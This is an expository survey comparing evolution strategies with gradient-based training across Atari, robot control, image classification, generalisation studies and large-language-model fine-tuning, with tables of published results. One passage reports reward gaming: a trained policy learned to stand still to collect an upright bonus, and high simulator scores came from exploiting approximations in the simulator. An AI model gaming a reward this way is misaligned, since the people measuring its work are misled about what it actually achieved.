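Random search also beats A2C on six of the games, using the A2C scores that Salimans and colleagues published. Those scores come from the standard starts, so they avoid the human starting positions that might make the comparison with A3C seem unfair. The results match the A3C comparison except that random search loses on Kangaroo and wins on Zaxxon.

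Some of the random networks played surprisingly well. In Frostbite, the player jumps back and forth across moving rows of ice to build an igloo, then enters it for a large reward. One random network did this repeatedly and scored 3,620. To check that this was not just a lucky sequence of moves, Such and colleagues ran it from 200 other random starts, and its median score was 3,170. DQN averaged 797 after more than a week of training.

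The GA scored higher than random search on all 13 games, significantly so on 9. But its three wins over all the other methods came on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, the same three games where random search beat DQN. On Skiing and Venture, the GA passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection. On these games, good networks are common enough to find by chance, yet the gradient methods miss them. Such and colleagues suggest that local optima or noisy gradient estimates may be the cause. The GA's wins are therefore stronger evidence that the other methods failed on these games than that selection is powerful.

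The robot benchmarks turned out to have a similar weakness. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, replaced the neural network with a single matrix M, which multiplies the robot's state to give the torques. For the humanoid, with 376 inputs and 17 outputs, that means 6,392 weights and no hidden layers. Their algorithm, augmented random search (ARS), is "random" only in how it picks directions. It tests each random change δ together with its opposite and then moves M by a weighted average:

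M ← M + (α / bs) Σ [ R(M + σδ) − R(M − σδ) ] δ

Here R is the reward for an episode, b is the number of directions used and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. ARS is an evolution strategy by the definition used here. It differs from the OpenAI version mainly in that it trains a linear policy instead of a neural network, uses the rewards themselves instead of their ranks and, in one version, ignores the directions that gave the lowest rewards.

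Mania and colleagues compared it with the figures that Salimans and colleagues published for the ES and TRPO. The table gives the millions of steps each method needed to reach TRPO's score.

| Task | ARS, linear policy | ES, neural network | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| Hopper | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.59 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Walker | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

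ARS needed less experience than the ES on all four tasks and less than TRPO on three. On the humanoid it passed 6,000 points in about 143,000 episodes and 16 hours of processor time, compared with 240 hours for the ES. It eventually reached 11,600 points, the highest score anyone had reported.

ARS had a much simpler policy to train, so its results don't by themselves show that exploring in the weights is more efficient than exploring in the actions. The fairer comparison is with a policy-gradient method that also trained linear policies, and Mania and colleagues include one, a natural gradient method from 2017. ARS reached the target on the hopper in 1,973 episodes, against 13,920 for the gradient method, and on the half-cheetah in 1,707 against 11,250. On the humanoid the two needed about the same number, roughly 130,000 for the gradient method. So ARS keeps part of its advantage when both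 methods train linear policies.

ARS had mixed results against newer gradient methods. After a million steps, it had beaten PPO on three tasks but scored 894 on the walker, where PPO scored about 3,500. SAC (soft actor-critic), a gradient method that learns repeatedly from stored experience, scored about 11,500 on the half-cheetah after ten million steps, compared with 5,024 for ARS.

Mania and colleagues warn that such numbers, including their own, are unreliable. They chose the best of many settings for each task, and the step counts leave out the experience used to find them. Across 100 random seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on the walker. During training, they also had to remove the bonus for staying upright, because with it ARS learned to stand still. On a simple textbook control problem, a method that first estimated the system's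 equations needed orders of magnitude less data than ARS.

Linear policies succeed on these tasks, so the tasks do not need a deep network. A method can score well on them without being good at training one, which makes a tie on MuJoCo weak evidence of how the methods compare on larger problems. Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also argues that high scores seem to come more from exploiting approximations in the simulator than from learning a sensible way to walk.

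### Which tasks suit which method?

If neither method is better overall, which one does better may depend on the type of task. In *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Methods in Continuous Control*, Zhang and Zaiane (2017) ran three algorithms of each kind on the same server, ten times each, for up to ten million steps. The evolutionary algorithms were CMA-ES, NEAT (which evolves a network's connections along with its weights), and an ES like OpenAI's. The gradient-based algorithms were parallel versions of A3C, PPO, and DDPG, which, like SAC, learns from stored experience.

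In Zhang and Zaiane's comparison, all three evolutionary methods learned to land a spacecraft, but most of the gradient methods got stuck. The lander keeps losing points as it descends, so an agent can settle for doing nothing until time runs out. On two tasks with a walking robot, most of the gradient methods did well and many of the evolutionary ones got stuck. Zhang and Zaiane conclude that evolution explores better and that gradient methods cope better with complicated movement. The conclusion about movement fits the results of Salimans and colleagues on the hopper and the walker, but the one about exploration rests on a single task. Zhang and Zaiane also tuned the main settings only on a simple pendulum, so poor settings may explain some of the failures.

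Zhang and Zaiane found that gradient methods made better use of larger networks than the ES did. On the harder walking task, the ES reached a reasonable score with 16 units per hidden layer but learned almost nothing with 64. Salimans and colleagues had found the opposite on Atari, where the larger of two networks did slightly better on average. The noise scale, σ, may explain the difference, because Zhang and Zaiane used the same σ for both sizes, and the same σ moves a larger network further from its starting point.

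*Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2019) compared the evolutionary methods with one another on a wide range of control problems. The OpenAI ES equalled or beat the others on all of them, so it fairly represents the evolutionary side. The paper also found that a reward function tuned for evolutionary methods may not suit gradient-based ones, and vice versa, which could have biased any of the comparisons above.

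### Comparisons since 2025

Researchers have recently tried evolution on larger and more modern networks. In *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, Lorenc and Neruda (2025) used the OpenAI ES to train a Decision Transformer, which chooses each action based on its recent observations and actions and the total reward it should still collect. Their humanoid version had about 825,000 weights, five times as many as the usual network, and their Atari version had about 2.5 million.

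The ES produced high-performing agents, but each run used 301 processor cores. The comparison with gradient methods is limited. Lorenc and Neruda first trained an online version of the Decision Transformer with its standard gradient method, but without the usual pretraining on recorded games, and it failed to improve efficiently. They then adapted TD3, another gradient method that learns from stored experience, and ran it for 1.5 million steps on one processor core and one graphics processor (GPU). They wanted only to check that evolution can train a network of this kind, not to find an advantage over gradient methods.

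Other researchers now use the two methods in sequence. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) starts with an ES and then switches to DQN or PPO. The ES stage sped up learning on the simple game Flappy Bird but helped little or not at all on harder tasks. *Finetuning Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Evolutionary Strategies* (2025) reverses the order for robots with fewer motors than joints. Gradient-based training comes first because it needs less experience, and an ES then improves the result on the real goal, such as the time or energy the robot takes to swing upright. The combination did better than gradient-based training alone. This order fits the older results better, because in them the ES fell behind on the harder parts of a task but could work with any score.

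Gradient methods are still more sample-efficient. Lorenc and Neruda accept this in both their earlier paper and its follow-up, *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Methods like SAC can learn from the same step many times, while an ES uses each episode's total reward only once.

The speed advantage of ES is much less clear than it was in 2017, when an ES could use over a thousand processor cores while gradient methods took about a day to learn the humanoid task. Today's simulators can run thousands of robots at once on a GPU, which also benefits gradient methods. For example, PPO used 2,048 parallel simulations in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*.

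Evolution can still save time as part of a hybrid. *EvoRL* (2025), which presents a software framework for running evolutionary reinforcement learning on GPUs, compares the time efficiency of TD3 and CEM-RL on identical machines. CEM-RL, which combines TD3 with the cross-entropy method, was more time-efficient. But it also uses gradient descent, so this result does not show that an ES alone would beat PPO on the same hardware.

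## How well do evolved networks classify images?

An evolution strategy (ES) can train a network to classify handwritten digits and small photographs almost as well as gradient descent, but it needs far more computation. Evolution is at its greatest disadvantage in image classification because every training image comes with its correct label, so backpropagation can find the exact slope of the loss with little computation. In games and robot control, gradient methods also have to estimate the slope from random attempts, so they lose much of this advantage.

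The usual gradient method for images is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the slope on a small random batch of training images at each update.

### Measuring an evolution strategy against the true gradient

Researchers can use labelled images to check directly how close an ES comes to the gradient. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, did this with a network of 3,274,634 weights on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. At each update, the ES scored every perturbed copy of the network on the same batch of 50 images, with a noise scale σ of 0.002. Backpropagation computed the true gradient for the same images and weights, but only for comparison.

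With 10,000 copies, the correlation between the ES's estimate and the true gradient averaged 3.9% and stayed at that level throughout the run. The network still classified 96.99% of the test images correctly after 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69% for SGD. Such a poor estimate can work partly because SGD's own direction is also unreliable. The true gradients from two random batches had a correlation of only 39%.

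Full training runs with much larger populations would have taken too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues simulated the ES by adding random noise to the true gradient until the correlation between the noisy and true gradients fell to the level they wanted. For a correlation of ρ, the noise has to be √(1 − ρ²)/ρ times as strong as the gradient, which is about 26 times for 3.9% and 5 times for 20%. When the simulation and the real ES used the same sequence of batches, their learning curves were almost identical, down to the small rises and falls. Those fluctuations must therefore have come mainly from the choice of images in each batch and not from the ES's noise.

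The stand-in made it possible to predict how an ES would do after 40,000 updates.

| Method | Correlation with true gradient | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100% | 99.11% |
| Stand-in for ES | 20% | 98.99% |
| Stand-in for ES | 4% | 98.39% |

Zhang and colleagues held the weights fixed and added copies to a real ES's estimate until the correlation reached 20%, which took about 274,000 copies. This fits the square-root rule for averages, since 27 times as many copies gave about five times the correlation.

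These results support the theory that an ES with a small σ is SGD with added noise. They don't show what happens with a larger σ, where the theory predicts a difference. Matching learning curves show that two networks are equally accurate, but their weights may still differ.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to reach 99% accuracy with a real ES, using a much smaller network of 28,938 weights. They scored each copy on its own random set of images, which had raised the large network's accuracy from 96.99% to 97.44%. With 10,000 copies, the small network reached about 98.7% and stayed below 99% even after 20,000 updates. With 50,000 copies it reached 99%, higher than any previously published result for an evolutionary method, including genetic algorithms (GAs). They tracked accuracy on the test images throughout training, so the 99% figure may be slightly too high.

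Each ES update took 50,000 evaluations of the network, whereas SGD needs one forward and one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues say that this much computation is clearly not worthwhile when the true gradient is available. To combine the results for the large network, one processor spent about 90 seconds per update adding up 10,000 noise vectors. When each copy changed only 5,000 of the weights, this step took 1.4 seconds, but the ES then needed 50,000 copies to reach the same accuracy.

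Scoring networks on small batches is an older way to reduce computation. In 2016, Morse and Stanley used it in a simple evolutionary algorithm that sometimes matched or beat SGD, though Zhang and colleagues point out that the networks were small.

### From digits to photographs

CIFAR-10 is a harder test, with small colour photographs in ten categories such as birds and ships. In *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019), Lenc, Elsen and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an ES that also adapts the noise scale of each weight. The table gives test accuracy after 20,000 updates.

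| Weights | SGD | ES, N = 10,000 | ES, N = 50,000 | ES, N = 100,000 | ES, N = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 359,000 | 88.70% | 80.03% | 86.32% | 88.17% | 89.48% |
| 896,000 | 88.79% | 81.48% | 87.08% | 88.47% | 89.08% |

With 200,000 copies, the ES did slightly better than SGD on both networks, but SGD had not finished learning. After 80,000 updates it reached 91.7% on the smaller network and 92.0% on the larger one, and with a network of 7.8 million weights it reached 94.6%. The ES also used far more computation. Its 20,000 updates with 200,000 copies each required four billion evaluations, each on a batch of 256 images.

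On MNIST, whether the evolution strategy (ES) or SGD was more accurate depended on the size of the network. With about 30,000 weights, the ES reached 99.18% accuracy and SGD reached 99.04%. With about three million weights, the ES reached 98.81% at best and SGD reached 99.33%.

Giving each copy of the network its own set of images helped on the MNIST digits, as Zhang and colleagues had also found, but hurt performance on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Lenc and colleagues suspect that scores on CIFAR-10 depended too much on which images a copy happened to get. The networks also needed batch normalization, much as the OpenAI ES had on Atari.

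Lenc and colleagues saw a more practical use for evolution in problems that have no gradient to follow. For example, engineers often remove most of a network's weights to make it smaller and faster, and the choice to keep or remove each weight has no gradient. Lenc and colleagues let an ES learn which weights to keep while SGD learned their values. The ES needed very few copies per update. With half the weights removed, the smallest network reached 87.3% accuracy with 2 copies and 88.7% with 200. They suggest that choosing which weights to keep is easier because networks tolerate the random loss of some weights.

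The hybrid was roughly as accurate as pruning, the standard method, which gradually removes the weights closest to zero. Evolution helped more on smaller networks. With 90% of the weights removed, the smallest network reached about 80% accuracy with an evolved choice of weights and between 64% and 71% with a fixed random choice. On the network with 7.8 million weights, the random choice was almost as good, reaching 90.0% to 90.6%, compared with 90.2% to 91.8% for the evolved choice.

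Other researchers evolve the architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of the layers. Real and colleagues at Google designed image classifiers this way, but trained the weights of every candidate by gradient descent. High scores from such systems show that evolution can find good architectures, but not that it can find good weights, which is the subject here.

### Where the gap stands now

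Recent work mostly applies evolution to networks that ordinary backpropagation cannot train. In a spiking network, a neuron either fires or stays silent, so the slope of its output is zero almost everywhere. Engineers usually handle this by treating the jump between the two states as a smooth curve during the backward pass. Patankar and Gowda (2026), in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, compared this method with an ES on a version of MNIST recorded by a motion-sensitive camera. The smooth-curve method reached 94.03% accuracy and the best ES 79.21%. They could run only 100 generations, so the ES might have improved with more. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, *Efficient training for large-scale optical neural network using an evolutionary strategy* (2025) reports 85.23% for a network that computes with light,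 trained by CMA-ES.

The forward gradient, a related method, shows how much of the difficulty comes from using random directions. It picks a random direction in weight space, computes the exact slope along it in a single forward pass, and moves the weights along it in proportion to that slope. It works like an ES with an infinitely small σ, and its estimate also gets noisier as the number of weights grows. Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, reduce this noise by computing the gradient of the last part of the network exactly and estimating only the rest.

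The method reached 60.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 35.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. On a small language model, using it to train the earlier layers at first gave a worse result than leaving them at their random starting values. The noise was changing those weights too much, and cutting their step size to 3% made the training useful.

*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) avoids the problem by evolving the signals that the network should produce at each layer for each image, rather than the weights. Gradient descent then trains the weights to produce those signals.

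Lenc and colleagues reached 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2019, which is still the best of these results for evolved weights. Fully training the same network with SGD gave a score about two points higher, and SGD on their largest network scored five points above the evolved result.

None of these results is for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand categories, but the MNIST experiments give a rough idea of how much computation ImageNet would take. In those experiments, the ES needed about one copy for every 12 weights to reach a correlation of 20%. At the same ratio, a common ImageNet network with about 25 million weights would need about two million copies per update. This estimate applies only to training from scratch. When fine-tuning a language model with billions of weights, an ES can make progress with 30 copies.

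### Do networks found without gradients generalise as well?

A network with far more weights than training images can fit those images perfectly in many ways, some of which fail on new images. SGD usually finds a solution that also works on new images. Many researchers attribute this to an implicit bias, a tendency of SGD to find solutions that generalise among the many that fit. The volume hypothesis instead holds that these solutions take up most of the space of weights that fit, so almost any method would find one. If that is right, evolved classifiers should generalise about as well as SGD's, but if SGD's bias is responsible, they could do worse.

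*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* made an early argument against a special role for SGD in generalisation. It trained one image classifier with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods, and all 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model. But a linear model is a weak baseline, and results differed between methods.

In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the idea in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with a method that favours no solution over another. Guess and check draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network classifies all the training images correctly. Labelling images by coin flips would get 32 of them right about once in four billion tries, so the method works only with tiny training sets. Chiang and colleagues used 2 to 32 images from two categories and a network with over 10,000 weights. They checked that such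 a network could fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong, so good test results were not guaranteed.

Chiang and colleagues found that the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as those trained by SGD, but only when the networks had similar training loss after adjusting for the size of the weights. They acknowledge that SGD does much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

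Two step-by-step searches, run on somewhat larger training sets, generalised about as well as SGD. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other looks for improvements at random around the best network so far, much as a simple GA does. Their results are only indirect evidence for the volume hypothesis, because neither search samples evenly from all the networks that fit the training data.

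Peleg and Hein (2024) replied in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They found that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from poorly chosen weights. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD stops while some images are still very close to the boundary between categories.

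Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing weights, each to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 examples. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard scaling of the starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guessing hardly changed, because rescaling a layer does not alter which category scores highest. They also started SGD from guessed networks that fitted the training examples perfectly, and it improved nearly all of them.

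This is strong evidence that SGD has a useful bias of its own, at least with so few images. But chance on this task is about 50%, and the guessed networks achieved about 70% of SGD's improvement over chance.

Peleg and Hein used the same comparison to test whether the effects of a network's width and depth come from SGD's bias or from the architecture. Widening the network improved results for SGD but not for guessing, which suggests that the benefit comes from SGD's bias. Adding layers made results worse for guessing and either worse or no different for SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Neither pattern seems to be general. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a deep network, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth.

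Larger training sets need a more sophisticated sampling method. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used one from statistical physics. It moves through the space of networks and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, which lets it estimate how many networks have each combination. They used these estimates to find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training images perfectly. The table shows the results for their basic network, with all ten categories.

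| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias matters most when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grows. This would explain why Peleg and Hein found a large gap while another group, with more data, found that typical solutions were as good as SGD's.

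On MNIST, though, the narrowing depends partly on how the gap is measured. The random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Every weight in the networks was either +1 or −1, which is unusual, and 600 images is only 1% of the full training set.

Theory now gives a reason why random solutions can be good at all. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D, chosen at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data, the error on new examples is at most about

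wdWD/n

ignoring logarithms and constants. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so the limit grows much more slowly with width than the number of weights does. This is because a small network can sit inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, which together take up far more space than the solutions that generalise badly. The result doesn't say that SGD is no better, and nobody could run the procedure on a network of useful size.

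Guessing is also much cruder than evolution. An ES with a small σ follows SGD's path on average, so it probably shares most of SGD's bias. A GA that only keeps or discards mutations has a weaker link to the gradient, and the closest test of such a GA here is the random search by Chiang and colleagues. A direct test would train the same classifier with SGD, an ES and a GA until each fitted the same images equally well, then compare their errors on new images.

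## Can evolution strategies match reinforcement learning on large language models?

An evolution strategy (ES) can fine-tune a large language model about as well as reinforcement learning on many maths and reasoning tasks, and it needs less memory. Studies differ on which method scores higher, mostly because they used different baselines, settings and budgets. In nearly all the successes, gradient descent had already trained the model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is the much shorter stage afterwards that adapts the model to particular tasks.

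### Why it seemed hopeless

Before 2025, researchers had mostly used ESs on networks with a few million weights or fewer, often with 10,000 or more copies per update. A model with seven billion weights would need almost 600 million copies per update to match the ratio of copies to weights that gave a 20% correlation with the true gradient on handwritten digits. Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the difficulty of exploring in the weights grows with the square of their number. Earlier attempts on language models therefore evolved only a small part of the network, such as 325 weights in the last layer.

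Qiu and colleagues evolved every weight, using only 30 copies of the model per update. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 38, it can answer 5 × 7 + 3. The reward depended on the complete answer, not on individual reasoning steps.

The table shows accuracy on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues first compared the ES with PPO and an early implementation of GRPO, and later added stronger versions of GRPO. Each reinforcement-learning column gives the best run.

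| Model | Before fine-tuning | First PPO and GRPO runs | Added GRPO runs | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

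The ES scored highest on all seven models, but its lead depended heavily on the baseline. The stronger baseline was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the adjustment for answer length. Against it, the lead fell from 22.5 points to 6.3 on the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 13.9 points to 0.9 on the smallest model.

Qiu and colleagues compared their ES on standard maths tests with three published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The ES was competitive with all three, although one was trained on different problems. It also raised one model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and another model's accuracy on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%. Qiu and colleagues report no reinforcement-learning results for Sudoku or ARC-AGI.

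### Why the studies disagree

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown test with the same ES code but took GRPO from verl, a widely used training library. GRPO scored 56.4% to ES's 53.0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 37.6% to 15.2% on Llama-3.2-1B. On three sets of maths problems, GRPO won five of the six comparisons, by at most about four points.

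The Llama result suggests that the original GRPO baseline was weak. The two studies' ES scores on that model are close, at 16.8% and 15.2%, while the best GRPO score rose from 14.9% to 37.6%. On the Qwen model, both methods scored much higher than in the original study, so the two studies probably also measured accuracy differently. Abdi and colleagues report each run's highest score on a validation set, which inflates the results for both methods.

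Hoy and colleagues, who tuned both methods, got a better result for the ES with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. On Countdown, the ES scored 75.1% after 100 iterations and 78.6% after 300, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. It also led after 100 iterations on maths problems and on yes-or-no questions about a text, but on chemistry it needed 300 iterations to get ahead. However, when they trained on the four tasks in sequence, the longer runs did more damage to what the model had learned earlier.

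None of these studies matched the computation of the two methods exactly, but Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did so in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* by counting arithmetic operations. For a model with P weights and an answer of L words, a forward pass takes about 2PL operations and a backward pass about 4PL. By their count, each GRPO answer needs a forward pass through the model, another through a frozen copy of the original, and a backward pass, or 8PL. An ES answer needs only one forward pass, or 2PL. They therefore compared ES using 32 copies, each answering every problem once, to GRPO sampling eight answers to every problem.

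They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a fourth on harder maths. The table shows how often a single answer was correct, and the last row is an average over four maths tests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 92.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% |

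GRPO improved single answers more than the ES did on every model. The ES did better when a model could make many attempts at each problem, a setting that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also studies.

GRPO and the ES were not perfectly matched. Common implementations of GRPO run the model forward once to write an answer and again to train on it. Ba and colleagues count only one of these passes, so GRPO may have used up to a quarter more computation than the ES. For the last row, they used an already released GRPO model instead of training one for the comparison.

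The ES may have stopped too early as well. Its step size, α, was 0.00025, a third of what Hoy and colleagues used with the same amount of noise. In the simple mathematical model described earlier, each update moves the weights uphill by α on average. Two passes through GSM8K take about 230 updates, so the total movement is about 0.06. For Hoy and colleagues, the total is 0.075 after 100 iterations and 0.225 after 300. But Ba and colleagues also trained GRPO with a tenth of the learning rate, so larger steps might have helped both methods.

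The studies also differ in the number of training problems. Hoy and colleagues and Abdi and colleagues used only 200 per task, while GSM8K has about 7,500. A model can more easily learn the quirks of such a small training set. But the size of the training set cannot explain why those two studies disagree, since both used 200 problems. More likely reasons are that they used different models and that only Hoy and colleagues tuned both methods for the experiment.

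ES's large early advantage on Countdown came mainly from weak baselines. With better baselines, ES and GRPO usually score within a few points of each other. GRPO's 22-point lead on Llama-3.2-1B is a clear exception, which suggests that one set of ES settings doesn't suit every model.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

An update from 30 copies moves the weights almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient, but this movement lowers the score only in directions where the score surface curves downwards. So the number of copies needed depends on how many such directions there are, not directly on the number of weights.

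The number of curved directions seems to be small in fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues found in 2026 that a few directions account for most of the curvature and most of the possible improvement. If only 1,000 directions are curved, then with 30 copies the sideways movement within them is α√(1,000/30), or about six times the uphill movement. Sideways movement in the other directions has almost no effect on the score.

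Gan and Isola (2026) add in *Neural Thickets* that good solutions to many tasks lie close together around the weights of a pretrained model. They cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning often works even when it can change the weights in only a few random directions. In one study, researchers taught a model to solve maths problems by adjusting just 13 numbers. If so many different changes can help, random noise is likely to contain part of a useful one.

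Experiments by Dailey and colleagues support this for the beginning of training. They made 300 perturbed copies of the original model at each of several noise levels. As the noise increased, the average score stayed about the same but the spread widened, so many copies beat the original. After 100 iterations of training, larger perturbations consistently lowered the score. Nearby solutions can therefore explain why an ES starts well, but its later progress depends on averaging many copies that are all worse than their parent.

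Small populations can also work without pretraining. Dailey and colleagues used 16 copies to train an image classifier with 60,000 weights from a random start, and it improved steadily even though the copies nearly always did worse than the parent.

Ba and colleagues found that larger language models need fewer copies. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and recorded the average training reward after 300 updates.

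| Model | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3B | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

Going from 16 copies to 64 raised the reward by 0.035 on the smallest model but by only 0.003 on the largest. Ba and colleagues suggest that useful changes are more common around the weights of larger models. But the larger models already solved most of the problems, which left less room for extra copies to help. A fairer test would match the difficulty of the problems to each model's ability.

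### How the reward changes the number of copies

MeZO, a 2023 method, can fine-tune a language model with a single noise vector per update, testing both the vector and its negative. It typically uses a score that changes at least slightly with almost any change to the weights, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one changes much less often.

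Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculated how often two copies get exactly the same reward, in which case comparing them gives no information. On a single problem that each copy solves with probability p, independently of the other, they tie with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 50% when p is 0.5 and 98% when p is 0.01. Ties are rarer with larger batches of problems and more common when the two copies tend to solve the same problems. Cho and Han's full formula, which includes both effects, was off by an average of two percentage points in 12 tests with Qwen models on GSM8K.

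They found that even two copies can be enough if the model is already fairly capable. Converting rewards to z-scores often makes such small populations fail. With two copies, the z-scores are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so a copy that solves one more problem than the other has as much influence as one that solves 50 more. Without z-scores, two copies improved accuracy on GSM8K and on a task of sorting questions into categories, but with them, training collapsed or made the model worse.

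Z-scores can still be a reasonable choice for larger populations. In the runs by Ba and colleagues, they gave higher rewards than unscaled scores. The usual population of 30 therefore works well with z-scored rewards, but it isn't a minimum for every ES.

### Memory and speed

An ES needs little more memory than running the model, but it is harder to make fast. A graphics processor (GPU) works fastest when it loads a weight once and uses it in many calculations, as it can when one model answers many questions at once. In an ordinary ES, each copy of the model has different weights, so the GPU has to load or generate a new set for every copy.

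Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix M from two random columns of numbers, a and b. The perturbed layer then computes

(M + σabᵀ)x = Mx + σa(bᵀx)

where x is the layer's input. The GPU can calculate Mx for all the copies together, and each copy adds only a cheap correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the noise takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. EGGROLL trained large populations about a hundred times faster than an ordinary ES, at up to 91% of the speed of just running the model.

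This noise is much more restricted than ordinary noise, but Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the restriction makes the gradient estimate only about 0.1% noisier for a matrix of that size, as long as the score surface is locally linear.

Sarkar and colleagues trained models on Countdown with EGGROLL and GRPO, using the same hardware and training time for both. EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on a single GPU, while GRPO had memory for only 64. The researchers also used EGGROLL to improve a model with 14 billion weights from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. GRPO could not train that model on their hardware because its optimizer, Adam, needed too much memory.

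These comparisons used RWKV-7, a language model that needs very little memory per answer, which allows an unusually large population. On Qwen, which has the more common transformer design, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well.

Kaya and Hashemi then made EGGROLL more efficient. Instead of testing each noise vector together with its negative, their version tests only the vector and compares its score with the average of the other copies, which leaves time for more updates. With the same running time, this raised the accuracy of a model with 14 billion weights on GSM8K from 71.2% to 79.1%, but brought no clear gain on Countdown. Most of their runs needed only one GPU. They compared two evolution strategies, so their results don't show how the new version would do against GRPO.

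### Evolving only a few thousand numbers

*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the search space. It first fine-tunes the model briefly by gradient descent on worked examples, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. It then fixes the directions of these corrections and evolves only their strengths with CMA-ES. A model with seven billion weights has about 2,000 to 4,000 of these strengths.

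On GSM8K, ESSA reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for GRPO and 79.1% for PPO when those methods also trained only LoRA corrections. GRPO reached 87.0% when it trained every weight. On a test of following exact instructions, ESSA scored 55.5%, about the same as PPO's 55.9%, while GRPO reached 69.2% when it trained every weight. Searching so few numbers can therefore limit the final score.

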